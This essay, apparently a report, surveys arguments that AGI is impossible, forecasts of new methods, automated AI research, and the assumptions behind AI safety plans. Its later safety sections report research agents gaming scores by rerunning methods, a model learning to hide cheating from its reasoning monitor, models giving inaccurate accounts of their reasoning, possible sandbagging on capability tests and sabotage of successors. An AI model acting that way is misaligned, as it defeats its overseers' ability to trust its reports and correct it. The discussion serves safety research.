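Sentences like G also exist for people. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered one in 1962: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he doesn't, the sentence is true, and everyone else can say so. This doesn't show that everyone else is more intelligent than Lucas.

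The argument also has little to do with how language models work. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, but a model that makes mistakes isn't consistent, and nothing prevents it from asserting G. Turing had already said in 1947 that nobody should expect a machine to be both infallible and intelligent.

Most logicians who have examined the argument reject it. Penrose accepts it and concludes that no computer could have human mathematical understanding. He therefore holds that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate, perhaps quantum effects in structures called microtubules. No experiment has shown that neurons work this way.

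### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reach an equally sweeping conclusion without any unknown physics. They first made their case in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restated it:

1. Human intelligence is the behaviour of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
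2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. No computer can therefore reproduce human intelligence.

In Landgrebe and Smith's sense, a complex system keeps evolving, depends on its context, never settles into equilibrium and has no fixed range of possible states. A complicated machine need not be complex in this sense. They rely most on a further property of complex systems, non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one case, followed for long enough, equals the average over many cases observed at the same time.

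They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so a large crowd of players gains 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as she loses, and one win and one loss together multiply her money by 0.9. If every player starts with £100, after 100 rounds the average holding is about £13,000, because a few players win enormous sums, while the typical player has about 50 pence.

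For Landgrebe and Smith, this matters because machine learning relies on the future resembling the data. A low average error on the training examples reliably predicts later performance only if later cases come from the same distribution. They argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the distribution keeps changing and no sample of past behaviour is adequate.

The gamble shows that a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to model, since a line of arithmetic predicts both the average and the typical result. Landgrebe and Smith accept this but say that the example doesn't carry over to real complex systems. They then need another reason why those systems can't be modelled well enough. When distributions change, a learned model is no longer guaranteed to work. That is a real problem for safety, but the model may still work.

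The essay answers two arguments that machines can match human competence. The first is a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right weights, and that it assumes a fixed function to approximate. The second is the principle that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. They call this an unproven conjecture, and add that a simulation would need the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure.

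These are good replies to anyone who thinks such principles make AGI inevitable. But refuting an argument that something is possible doesn't show that it is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith also object that an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment. But brains don't predict one exactly either, and an exact simulation of a competent person would presumably be as competent as that person.

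#### Does matching a competence require modelling its owner?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, had criticised the book three years earlier in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023). He distinguishes between simulating a person's ability, which means producing the same results by any method, and emulating it, which also requires going through the same internal steps. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can emulate the human brain. Rapaport replies that AGI requires only simulation, and that the simulation need only fall within the range of human ability.

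Existing systems support his argument. DeepMind built AlphaZero without modelling a grandmaster's brain, and AlphaFold doesn't follow the motion of every atom as a protein folds. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said that people can fly although they still don't understand feathers.

Defenders of the book could reply that these tasks are narrow, and that some competences involve dealing with people, as when a negotiator has to anticipate what the other side will do. But human negotiators do this by making rough guesses, without knowing anything about the other side's brains. Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". If a brain can do this without an exact model of the world, they have to explain why a machine would need one.

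Rapaport thinks that exact models might even be a hindrance, because a creature that took account of everything would never act. He similarly argues that Landgrebe and Smith demand the reliability of a mathematical proof from self-driving cars, when the useful comparison is with human drivers, who have accidents.

Rapaport also points out that "cannot" could mean either that nobody now knows how to model complex systems or that nobody ever could. Turing proved an impossibility of the second kind when he showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rapaport finds no such proof in the book, only evidence that present methods fall short and an appeal to eminent physicists who doubted that better mathematics would come. The 2026 essay does not supply a proof either. It says that the necessary models are unobtainable in practice, which is a much weaker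 basis for the claim that no machine will *ever* have general intelligence.

The argument may also prove too much. The essay counts all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex systems. Rapaport points out that the book's examples include steam engines and computers, which engineers can build.

Landgrebe and Smith make the testable prediction that machines will fail on tests whose material is new, continuously renewed and hard to optimise for, because the models won't cope with sequences unlike those in their training. Astra's success on unfamiliar games counts against the broad version of this prediction. The games have fixed rules, though, so this success doesn't rule out a narrower version about open-ended settings. The essay also reviews flaws in popular benchmarks and rightly acknowledges that these flaws don't show that AGI is impossible.

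### Van Rooij and colleagues on the difficulty of learning

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the most mathematical of these arguments. Van Rooij's group accepts that thinking is a form of computation, so a program with human-like intelligence could exist, but claims to have proved that nobody can find one by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

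They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any learning method, present or future. Her data are pairs (s, b), in which s is a situation and b is something a person might do in it. She has to find a program A, below some maximum size, that meets this standard:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of human-like behaviours in situation s, and n is the length of the description of a situation. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance that a random behaviour is human-like. The program must beat this chance by a margin ε(n), which can be tiny as long as it shrinks no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², the program needs to succeed only 1.01% of the time. Dr Ingenia's method also doesn't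 have to find such a program every time it runs.

According to the theorem, this task is intractable, which means roughly that the time required grows faster than any fixed power of n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies data in which each input has a label of 0 or 1 and guarantees that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, given standard assumptions in computer science. Van Rooij and colleagues then reason as follows:

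1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method that meets the standard.
2. Give it the data from the puzzle, treating the inputs as situations and the labels as human behaviour.
3. Test the program it finds on fresh data, and repeat the process several times.
4. If any of these programs clearly beats guessing, a perfect program exists. If none does, it almost certainly doesn't.
5. Dr Ingenia's method would then solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

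In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found a gap at step 2. He explains that the data in the puzzle can come from any distribution that a computer can efficiently sample. Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, which is highly structured. A model of human chess moves, for instance, can rely on the rules of chess. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on the puzzle's data, in which case step 4 doesn't follow.

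The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn *every* such distribution. Computer scientists have long known results of this kind. For example, cryptographic functions are designed so that nobody can quickly learn to predict their output from examples. To reach their conclusion about AGI, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would rule out tasks that machines can already learn. Replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, leaves every step of the proof unchanged, but networks learned to classify those photographs well in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

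Learning theory also has problems that are hard in general but often solved in practice. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes a proof that, under a certain assumption, no fast algorithm can learn every rule of the form "(A and B) or (C and not D) or ..." once the number of bracketed parts grows faster than the logarithm of the input length. Spam filters routinely learn rules of roughly this kind, because real email doesn't come from the worst possible distribution. An earlier proof in the same line of work relied on an assumption that later turned out to be false.

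A defender of the theorem could say that people can carry out almost any procedure, including cryptographic ones, so human behaviour contains hard cases after all. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for such procedures, and that their written steps would make the learning problem easier. Often somebody has also published the procedure as code. Repairing the proof would require finding an unlearnable part of human behaviour that matters and allowing for a learning system's built-in tendencies, which can make a hard problem easy if they suit the data.

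*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) gives a general reason to expect this. Averaged over every possible task, all learning algorithms do equally well, so a claim to learn "in general" always assumes some structured range of tasks. The same is true of people. Children learn to behave like the adults around them in a few years, helped by evolved tendencies, but they would do no better than a computer on the puzzle's data.

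Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that existing AI systems fail to meet the theorem's very low standard. This claim is hard to believe for text. A random guess from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would match the next token in a human text about 0.003% of the time, while Chinchilla typically assigned the correct token a probability of about 14%. Success at one level of complexity can't refute a theorem about how difficulty grows, but it shows that present models predict one kind of human behaviour at well above chance.

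Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is feasible. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable. Their theorem leaves the question open.

### How much each argument would rule out

These arguments have very different consequences for planning, even for someone who accepts them.

| Argument | What it would rule out if sound | Failure to look for |
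|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus | Programs made of explicit rules and, in his later view, human-like skill in machines without human-like bodies and needs | Odd judgements about what matters in everyday situations, and clumsiness in physical work |
| Fodor | Methods that can't draw efficiently on everything a system knows, which on a strict reading includes every digital computer | Missing a known fact from another subject that changes the answer |
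| Lucas and Penrose | Any computer | None that anyone could test in practice |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Any computer | Breakdowns in open-ended settings that keep changing |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | Human-like AI that anyone produces by learning from data, even with future methods | Behaviour that careful tests show to be unlike a person's, especially in complex situations |

If Lucas and Penrose or Landgrebe and Smith were right, only the non-general scenario would be possible as long as machines are computers. Dreyfus and Fodor allow for the new-method scenario. A robot that learned through its own body might satisfy Dreyfus, and a system that kept revising all of its knowledge might satisfy Fodor on the less strict reading of his argument. None of the five arguments applies only to the language models of 2026, so anyone who doubts only those models needs a more specific reason, such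 as their lack of lasting memory.

A six-month trial in an unfamiliar job would show whether models need to keep learning after release, and could also test the predictions of Dreyfus, Fodor, and Landgrebe and Smith. Customers, rules and colleagues would change during the trial, and researchers would record whether the system noticed what mattered. Repeated failure as models improved would support all three positions, though it wouldn't show which was right. Success would undermine most of Landgrebe and Smith's case.

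The prediction from van Rooij and colleagues needs a different test, because a machine can be competent without resembling a person. AlphaZero, for example, won with moves that surprised grandmasters.

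## Whether automated research could find a missing method

Many critics of current methods accept that a different kind of machine could have general intelligence. If they are right, when such a machine is built depends on how soon someone finds the missing method, and AI systems may do much of the searching. Whether narrow research systems could find it depends on what kind of work the discovery requires.

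### The waiting-time argument

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) that AGI could be close even if language models never reach it. He relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a situation that has lasted *a* years will probably last about *a* years more. Suppose the last comparable advance came *a* years ago, and the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between that advance and the next. The next one arrives within *t* years only if at least a/(a + t) of the gap has already passed, so

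chance of another advance within t years = t / (a + t)

Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. With a = 9, the formula gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within 3 years, 50% within 9 years, and 75% within 27 years. Alexander points out that many believers in language models expect AGI in about 3 years.

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If research towards a new method also ran twice as fast, each year would count as two, and the formula would become 2t/(a + 2t). The chance within 3 years would rise to 40%, and it would reach 50% after 4.5 years.

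| Starting point for the count | a | Within 3 years | Within 3 years at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 | 60% | 75% |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 40% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 27% |
| First description of catastrophic forgetting (1989) | 37 | 8% | 14% |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 5% | 9% |

The starting point matters much more than the doubling. All the dates except 1989 come from Alexander's list of landmarks, and he uses 2017 and 2010 because critics such as LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong with language models. The formula estimates when some advance of a given size will arrive, which may not be the missing method. If only one in three major advances would supply that method, the 25% falls to about 8%.

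Counting from when researchers identified a particular problem gives a similar figure. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, and no frontier model yet learns continually through its weights. This suggests the problem is hard, although for most of those years few people worked on it and nobody had large models to test.

Alexander argues that even if the easy ideas are gone, the next advance need not take longer, because the number of researchers has grown fast enough to compensate. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander attributes most of that time to building larger systems, which laboratories now have. This second argument is weaker if the new method runs badly on existing chips.

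He also expects laboratories to ignore new methods while scaling works, then try the proposals they already have once it stops. To do that, they would have to notice that it had stopped. A model without lasting memory could keep scoring higher on mathematics and programming tests for years, so its scores might never show that anything was missing.

The doubling also relies on the assumption that speed on familiar tasks carries over to discovery. The rate of discovery is roughly the number of ideas tested per year multiplied by the chance that each is the right one. If AI lets a laboratory test ten times as many ideas but each is a tenth as likely to be right, the search goes no faster.

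### The case that AI could find it

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to take over all of AI research soon. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement, and a 30% chance for 2027.

He thinks AI research is mostly like building with Lego, rather than like discovering general relativity. Researchers enlarge a system that works, see what breaks, repair it and enlarge it again. AI is already very good at parts of this. In one Anthropic test, models try to speed up a small training program. Their average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, while a person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Models did less well at adapting small language models to particular tests. The best agents scored 25 to 28%, while human researchers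 had reached 51%.

This kind of research could produce much of the progress in the continuation scenario, but it might not find a missing method. Clark says that AI can't yet invent radical new ideas, though he thinks larger models may become creative enough to do so. In May, he had little evidence for this. Mathematicians had directed a Gemini model at about 700 Erdős problems and obtained 13 solutions, only one of which they found interesting. He also thought it a mildly bad sign that no AI had produced anything more striking than Move 37, a surprising move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo ten years earlier. Astra's later results in mathematics make his hope more reasonable, at least in a field where software can check proofs.

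If no model can train its successor by the end of 2028, Clark will conclude that current methods have a fundamental deficiency and that people will have to invent the fix. That conclusion would be premature, because the attempt might also fail for lack of money or chips.

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), addresses new methods more directly. It describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence: further scaling, a paradigm shift, large groups of cooperating agents, and recursive improvement. A paradigm shift could also matter before AGI, since the paper reports a fairly broad consensus that today's approach, in which a model's weights stay fixed after training, won't reach human-level AGI.

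They distinguish a paradigm shift from an evolution of current methods. Continual learning, longer memory and world models are evolutions, because many researchers already work on them with frontier models. A paradigm shift would be something like a completely new architecture or training procedure, perhaps on a different kind of hardware. They think the effects of such a shift are nearly impossible to predict.

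Automated research has a much better chance of finding a missing ingredient that researchers have already named, because they can design a test for it. To test continual learning, for example, a laboratory could teach a model fifty new skills one after another, then score it on all fifty and on its old abilities. Agents could use that score as a verifier while searching for better training methods, much as AlphaEvolve searches for better programs. Each trial would require more computation than AlphaEvolve's, and a method might pass the test without producing the kind of learning that people do at work.

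Genewein and colleagues also think that AI systems short of AGI could speed up the search for a new method. They cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many more people takes years, but a laboratory could run 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by moving chips from other work. Their comparison assumes that each artificial researcher is as good as a human one, including at deciding what to work on.

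### Research judgement

The choice of a research question has no verifier, and in practice people still make it. In a later lecture, *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story*, Clark describes an Anthropic experiment in which one person set some of the initial directions and nine agents did the research. In The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, the AI researcher Herbie Bradley predicts that models will take over junior research work but not research taste, creativity or the planning of a long-term agenda.

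Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions whose answers nobody had published. They took the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble a model's training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips for each question. The original authors then graded its paper as if reviewing it for NeurIPS.

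The agents did all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun well, with hypotheses similar to the authors' own first ideas, but gave these up after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data. In the data project, the agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it settled for a negative result and never tried a fundamentally different approach.

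An AI reviewer repeatedly told the agents that their drafts weren't good enough and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use such reviews to train better researchers. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones or rejects everything.

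Two papers are also a very small sample. An agent that succeeded one time in five would still fail both times in 64% of cases. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. A rerun of the data project with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same faults, which makes it less likely that one model or its software caused them. Newer models may do better, but a good conference paper has to meet a much lower standard than a new method for building AI.

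#### Newer studies

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. Each model read seven recent papers on language processing, then proposed and ranked small follow-up experiments. Other AI agents then ran all of them. AI judges considered 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. Of those, 73 also went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way. Only about 5% of the experiments that ran opened a new direction.

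The models were better at generating ideas than at choosing between them. A model's first choice was the judges' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but the experiment it had written down first was the favourite about as often. When AI judges saw only the paper and the proposals, they chose a non-obvious experiment first less often than chance would predict. A developer who used such judges as a verifier would probably train research agents to prefer obvious ideas. Kanke had no human researchers for comparison, and models supplied all the labels, so people might not do much better.

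In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared research proposals from AI agents with papers by people. They gave the agents the research literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and checked how well these matched what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the human papers about 18% as well as the human papers matched one another. The agents often found the same problems as people but rarely the same concrete approaches. Making a group of agents up to 17 times larger did not bring it near the human level, so for these agents, testing more ideas did little to make up for weaker ones.

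Zhong and colleagues checked whether low scores could be a sign of originality, since an original idea would also match few human papers. Experts rated proposals and human papers without knowing which were which, and the proposals that matched no human paper did worst. Experts can miss the value of an unfamiliar idea, but it's unlikely that many of these proposals were overlooked breakthroughs. The models included some small, cheap ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so frontier models might score higher.

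Agents can still fall short when given a research direction. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists chose a follow-up to an existing paper and listed what a good version would need. The agents wrote plausible papers, but none met the scientists' standard. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) concludes from a separate set of long tasks that current agents resemble engineering optimisers more than independent researchers.

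The best evidence on the other side is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which held the research problem constant and measured how much computation a researcher's experiments needed to reach a given score. A model that matches the best human expert with half the computation has twice the expert's "experimental taste". On eight tasks, with 24 human experts for comparison, models' experimental taste doubled about every three months after December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). Before that, it doubled every 14 months.

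These results are compatible with the others because each TasteVal task has a score to aim for. AI is rapidly getting better at choosing the next experiment once somebody has set the problem. The doubled speeds in the waiting-time table may even be too slow if there is a good test for the missing method. But if nobody knows what is missing, the tests of open-ended judgement are more relevant, and they give little reason to expect much acceleration yet.

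#### Recognising a new method

Past breakthroughs often did well on ordinary tests. In 2012 a deep network won a major image-recognition competition by a wide margin, and in 2017 the transformer beat the best translation systems with much less training compute. An automated researcher with the right idea could have recognised its value from the scores.

Deep learning took much longer to reach that point. For years neural networks often did no better than simpler methods, because researchers lacked the data and computing power to show what large ones could do. An agent that tested them in 1995 would probably have dropped them, much as Kirgis and colleagues' agents dropped their hypotheses after small experiments. Kanke's experiments had to finish within 45 minutes on a single chip, which is also far too little computation to reveal a method that works only at large scale.

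Automated research is therefore most likely to find new methods whose value is clear from a cheap test. A method that looks mediocre until someone spends $100 million on it needs a sponsor who believes in it despite the early results. According to Kanke, METR found no evidence in early 2026 that any of four frontier laboratories relied on agents to make such budget decisions.

### If no computation can supply the ingredient

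Automated research could find a missing method only if one exists. If Penrose is right that no program can have human mathematical understanding, and general intelligence requires it, automated research will never find a generally intelligent program, just as a faster computer would never find the largest prime number. The search could succeed without producing what Searle calls "understanding", because a machine could match people without it.

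Even on Penrose's view, narrow AI might help people build another kind of machine. A system can help create something that has a property it lacks. AlphaFold isn't alive, but biologists use its predictions to study living things. If neurons relied on an unknown physical process, AI could analyse the experiments and help design devices that use that process. The pace of progress would then depend largely on laboratory work.

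Lerchner, a co-author of the DeepMind paper, argues that computation alone can't produce fundamentally new concepts, because doing so requires a being with experiences that can connect symbols to physical reality. On this view, AI can combine human concepts at superhuman speed but can't add to them. If the missing method required a new concept, people would have to supply it, and AI could speed up only the work around it.

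In support, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern language model trained on a huge amount of text containing only science from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model would work out general relativity. They are probably right, but no scholar of 1650 would have managed it either. People needed more than 250 years of measurements, new instruments and arguments, none of which the model has. A fairer test would let it run experiments. If it still never formed a useful concept absent from its training data, Lerchner's claim would be much more convincing.

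If nobody can build the ingredient into a machine, the non-general scenario holds for every planning period, but AI could still become extremely powerful. Genewein and colleagues point out that even if Lerchner's barrier kept each system near human level, large groups of fast systems might together achieve far more than any person.

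## Safety plans that assume current methods continue

AI companies have to prepare for dangerous systems before anyone knows whether general intelligence requires a method that hasn't been discovered yet. Most of their technical safety work assumes that developers will build advanced AI with methods much like today's. Researchers call work based on this assumption prosaic alignment, where alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers intend.

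### Christiano's argument for starting with current methods

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the case for prosaic alignment in 2016, when language models could barely write a coherent paragraph. He wanted researchers to work on aligning "prosaic" AGI, meaning a system that matches people but is built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He expected developers to train it mainly by reinforcement learning, which can make a system score well on anything a program can measure, but nobody knew how to use that method to make a system do what people want.

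He imagined a company run entirely by such a system, with profit as its reward. It might sell cheaper goods, but it might also manipulate competitors and influence governments if that paid better. The shareholders would benefit while they controlled the system's hardware and reward. As AI improved, the company could become more powerful than its owners or the police.

Christiano wanted prosaic AGI to be the largest focus of alignment research, even though he put its probability at only "more than 10%". Researchers could start immediately because they already had relevant systems to experiment on. He also expected that AGI built another way would share many techniques with current systems, so some of the work would still be useful.

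His argument also depends on timing. He guessed that an hour of alignment work is about ten times as valuable if powerful AI arrives within 15 years, since fewer people will have had time to work on the problem. If it arrives that early, existing methods are also more likely to have been enough. Suppose a laboratory thinks current methods have a 30% chance of producing AGI, and that alignment work is worth ten times as much if they do. Work on current methods then has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 = 3, against 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for work on the alternatives. The laboratory should therefore concentrate on current methods even though it thinks they probably won't produce AGI.

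This calculation assumes that a new method would arrive late. If automated research found one within a few years, work on the alternatives would be just as urgent, and the comparison would be 3 against 7. The best remaining reason to start with current methods would be that nobody can experiment on a method that doesn't exist yet.

Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning a prosaic AGI was probably infeasible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because the argument has to cover every possible approach. Strong evidence that the researchers were right would also be valuable, since it would show companies and governments that they couldn't build the system first and catch up on safety later.

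### The assumptions in Google DeepMind's plan

Google DeepMind has been unusually clear that its safety plan depends on current methods. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is a plan for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It focuses on misuse, in which a person uses AI to do harm, and misalignment, in which the AI knowingly does something harmful that its developers did not intend. It lists five assumptions about how AI will develop.

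The plan's most basic assumption is that the current paradigm will continue. The paradigm is defined broadly, as learning and search that developers scale up with more computation and data and make more efficient with better algorithms. This assumption supports the decision to shape AI's behaviour mainly through training. Training needs a signal of whether an action was good, so a central part of the plan is "amplified oversight", which uses AI to help people judge work that they couldn't check alone.

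Shah and colleagues' evidence is mostly about resources. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and they cite an estimate that a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030. Companies have also built data centres and trained engineers for current methods, which puts any rival method at a disadvantage. But Shah and colleagues concede that rising costs could give companies a reason to look for cheaper methods.

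They consider two ways this assumption could fail. If progress stalls before AI can do severe harm, much of their research becomes less relevant, but there is also less danger. If a new paradigm replaces current methods, they will have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach. AI could become dangerous well before it became general, so a stall short of general intelligence might not fall under the first case.

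Their second assumption is that AI will keep improving past the level of the best people. For this reason, the plan doesn't rely on human supervisors alone, and they expect AI to eventually do most of the intellectual work of safety research. If AI did stop at human level, experts could check its work directly, although they would struggle with the amount of it.

Shah and colleagues are very uncertain about when powerful AI will arrive, but think it is plausible by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" plan, made of safeguards that a developer could quickly add to existing training. This plan leaves out more basic research, which might take many years but could provide stronger guarantees.

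The paper assumes that automated research might start a feedback loop, which it analyses with the λ/β growth model. This possibility supports using AI to speed up safety research. The paper predicts that AI will help safety and capability research about equally at first, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and preparing data, but it describes whether this will last as uncertain. It also expresses the hope that an aligned model will do its best to align its successor, but a misaligned one might sabotage the work.

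The last assumption, approximate continuity, is that gradual increases in computation and research effort won't produce sudden large jumps in general ability. Progress can still be fast. Suppose every tenfold increase in computation adds 10 points on some scale of ability. A laboratory that tests its models after every doubling sees steps of about 3 points, whether a doubling takes four months or one. The assumption supports testing safeguards on each new generation and postponing work on risks that are still several generations away.

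One of those postponed risks, goal drift, already deserves another look. Goal drift happens when a model learns so much while working that its aims change after safety training has ended. Shah and colleagues thought that models learned too little from their context for this to be a near-term problem. They mentioned ARC-AGI as a test of that kind of learning and recommended watching for progress. Astra's success at unfamiliar games is such progress, so the reason for postponing the problem is weaker than it was in 2025. The result doesn't show goal drift itself, because a player can learn new rules without changing its aims.

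### How hard alignment might be

Whether current methods lead to AGI is a separate question from whether anyone can make the result safe. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) described three possible answers to the second question:

- In the optimistic case, existing techniques such as training on human feedback are largely enough, and the main dangers are misuse and the social effects of AI.
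- In the intermediate case, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- In the pessimistic case, nobody can reliably control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

Current methods could produce AGI in any of these cases, and a new method could be easier or harder to align. Anthropic planned to learn which case was true by testing its techniques on increasingly capable models. It also warned that the pessimistic case might look like the optimistic one until AI became very powerful, so good results on weak models would not rule out the pessimistic case.

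Anthropic's June 2026 document on AI that builds itself describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because good research judgement needs a new design to replace the transformer. In the second, AI does most of the research while people set its direction. In the third, AI builds its own successors. The company thinks a stall is unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving, but the abilities it can't measure might be the ones that need a new design.

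### Four tools and what they need from a model

#### Training on feedback

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a partial answer to the problem he had described. People compare pairs of outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the score that the reward model gives an output. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance is 73%. Reinforcement learning then trains the main model to produce outputs with high scores. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, without anyone writing a formula for one. Developers now get many of their comparisons from other AI models.

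Using judges' preferences to shape a system's behaviour works if the system learns its behaviour through training and the judges can recognise the better output. If they prefer a confident mistake to a hesitant correct answer, training makes the model more convincing instead of more accurate. The behaviour also has to last after release. Fixed weights help, but a model can still act differently in situations its training didn't cover.

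#### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a network. One technique, the sparse autoencoder, describes the network's activity at a given point as a sum of recurring patterns:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The list of numbers h is the activity, each d is a pattern the autoencoder has learned, and each f is how strongly that pattern is present. For any one input, almost all the f's are zero. Researchers can look at which texts activate a pattern and work out what it represents. Anthropic used a related technique to find Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal features for Texas. If a pattern reliably appeared when a model was lying, a developer could watch for it during use.

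To interpret a network, researchers need access to its internal activity, and its concepts have to correspond to patterns that keep roughly the same meaning across inputs. The network they study must also be the one people use. Even for Haiku, this kind of analysis usually gave no satisfying explanation, so failing to find a pattern for lying would be weak evidence of honesty.

#### Written reasoning

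A model's written reasoning is much easier to read than its internal activity. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) studied AI agents that do alignment research. Another model searched the agents' records, including their reasoning, for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 cases. Most of the agents that cheated had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score, and one wrote that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

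This tool depends on a limitation of transformers. A transformer performs a fixed number of steps for each token, so it has to write down intermediate results to do a long calculation. The text is therefore part of the calculation when the problem is hard, but the model can solve an easy problem internally and then give an inaccurate account of how it got the answer, as Haiku did when it wrote that it had carried the one.

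Training can also make a model's written reasoning less useful. In an experiment that OpenAI published in 2025, a model penalized for writing about cheating learned to cheat without mentioning it. For the same reason, Shah and colleagues warn developers against using a monitor's verdicts as a training signal. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its models' written reasoning had become less informative. Monitoring this reasoning, a safety tool designed for current methods, can therefore become less effective even while those methods continue.

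#### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised to add stronger safeguards. For example, a company might test whether its model can find and exploit flaws in software, and restrict access once the model reaches a certain score. Shah and colleagues suggest using forecasts to decide when to start preparing the safeguards.

Testing a model for dangerous abilities works only if the test reveals what the model can do, which it won't if the model deliberately performs badly. The model also must not gain a dangerous ability after the test, and ability has to grow gradually enough to give a warning. Fixed weights and approximate continuity make these last two conditions more likely, but better software around a model can still increase what it can do.

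### Acceleration thresholds

Faster progress leaves less time between a warning and the danger. Suppose a company needs new safeguards when its models score 60 on a test, and begins preparing them at 50. If scores rise by 2 points a month, it has five months. If they rise by 4 points a month, it has two and a half months, even though the models pass through the same scores.

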